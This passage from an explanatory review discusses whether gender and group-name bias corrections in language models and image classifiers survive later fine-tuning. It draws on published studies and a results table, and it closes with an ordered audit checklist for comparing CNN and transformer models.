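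Zhang and colleagues also attacked the eight networks from their comparison of CNNs and transformers, and found that none was consistently more resistant than the others. However, the strength of an attack depended on the network used to build it. Attacks built with DeiT were the weakest, even though DeiT has the same architecture as ViT, so an audit that uses only one type of network could miss some of the risk.

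### Whether the cue returns

The most direct evidence comes from language models. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, reduced gender bias in seven pretrained models from the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families, then fine-tuned them on other tasks. They tracked the bias scores of one BERT and one RoBERTa model over 5,500 training steps. The scores rose during fine-tuning on all three tasks, whether or not the models had been corrected. Some corrected models scored worse than the originals.

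Part of this rise may come from the model learning the task. A classifier that cannot yet tell a nurse from a surgeon cannot be consistently more accurate for one gender. Comparing corrected and uncorrected models at the same step is therefore more informative than the rise itself.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) found in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* that some of the benefit remains after further fine-tuning. They trained RoBERTa to detect hate speech on half of a dataset, with a penalty for relying on group names such as "Muslim", then fine-tuned it on the other half without the penalty. The table shows two measures of excess false alarms on text that mentions these groups; lower is better.

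| Training | Template sentences | Posts from the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| No correction in either stage | 17.7 | 37.4 |
| Correction in the first stage only | 10.0 | 34.3 |
| Correction during training on the second half | 4.8 | 18.7 |

Correcting only the first stage produced about 60% of the possible improvement on the template sentences but only 17% on the posts. Freezing the corrected features did not reliably preserve the benefit. It reduced bias when the model moved from one hate-speech dataset to another, but increased bias on most measures when the order of the datasets was reversed.

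Jin and colleagues claim that a correction is only partly preserved through fine-tuning, and they report exceptions. Kaneko and colleagues describe this study as claiming that fine-tuning leaves corrected models unaffected, and present their own results as contradicting it. The studies also made their corrections differently: Kaneko and colleagues used general news text, while Jin and colleagues used a labelled task. Together the results suggest that a correction can survive further training, but that its survival shouldn't be assumed.

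There is little direct evidence that a removed cue returns in image classifiers. The closest is Park and colleagues' earlier result that one epoch with a perfectly predictive texture undid most of the benefit of training on uninformative textures. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (2023) reports that a biased second task can also change a model's bias on an unbiased first task. A useful test would be to correct a CNN and a ViT, fine-tune both on data where the cue again predicts the label, and track worst-group accuracy during training.

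The cue can also reappear in a different form. An uncorrected ResNet-50 lost 27 points of accuracy when images carried the Chinese watermark from ImageNet-W, but only 3 to 12 points when the watermark used other text. Passing a test with one version of a cue is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores other versions.

### What to check, in order

1. Measure accuracy for every combination of the label and the known cues, before and after the correction, on images that played no part in it.
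2. Measure accuracy on images without the cue, to detect collateral damage.
3. Alter other suspected cues, separately and together, and record changes in the scores as well as the answers.
4. If the features will be reused, fit a new final layer to the original biased data and repeat the first check.
5. Repeat the first three checks after any further training and whenever the source of the images changes.
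6. If the training data are private, run a membership inference attack and report the results for each group.

The first three checks matter most when comparing two architectures. The networks may switch to different cues, and testing only the original cue would favour the network whose new cue is missing from the test. Accuracy on clean images should be considered together with the improvement on images with the cue, because an edit that does nothing also leaves accuracy on clean images unchanged. If both models will be trained further, the fifth check matters as much, and it should use the same new data for both models and settings tuned separately for each.
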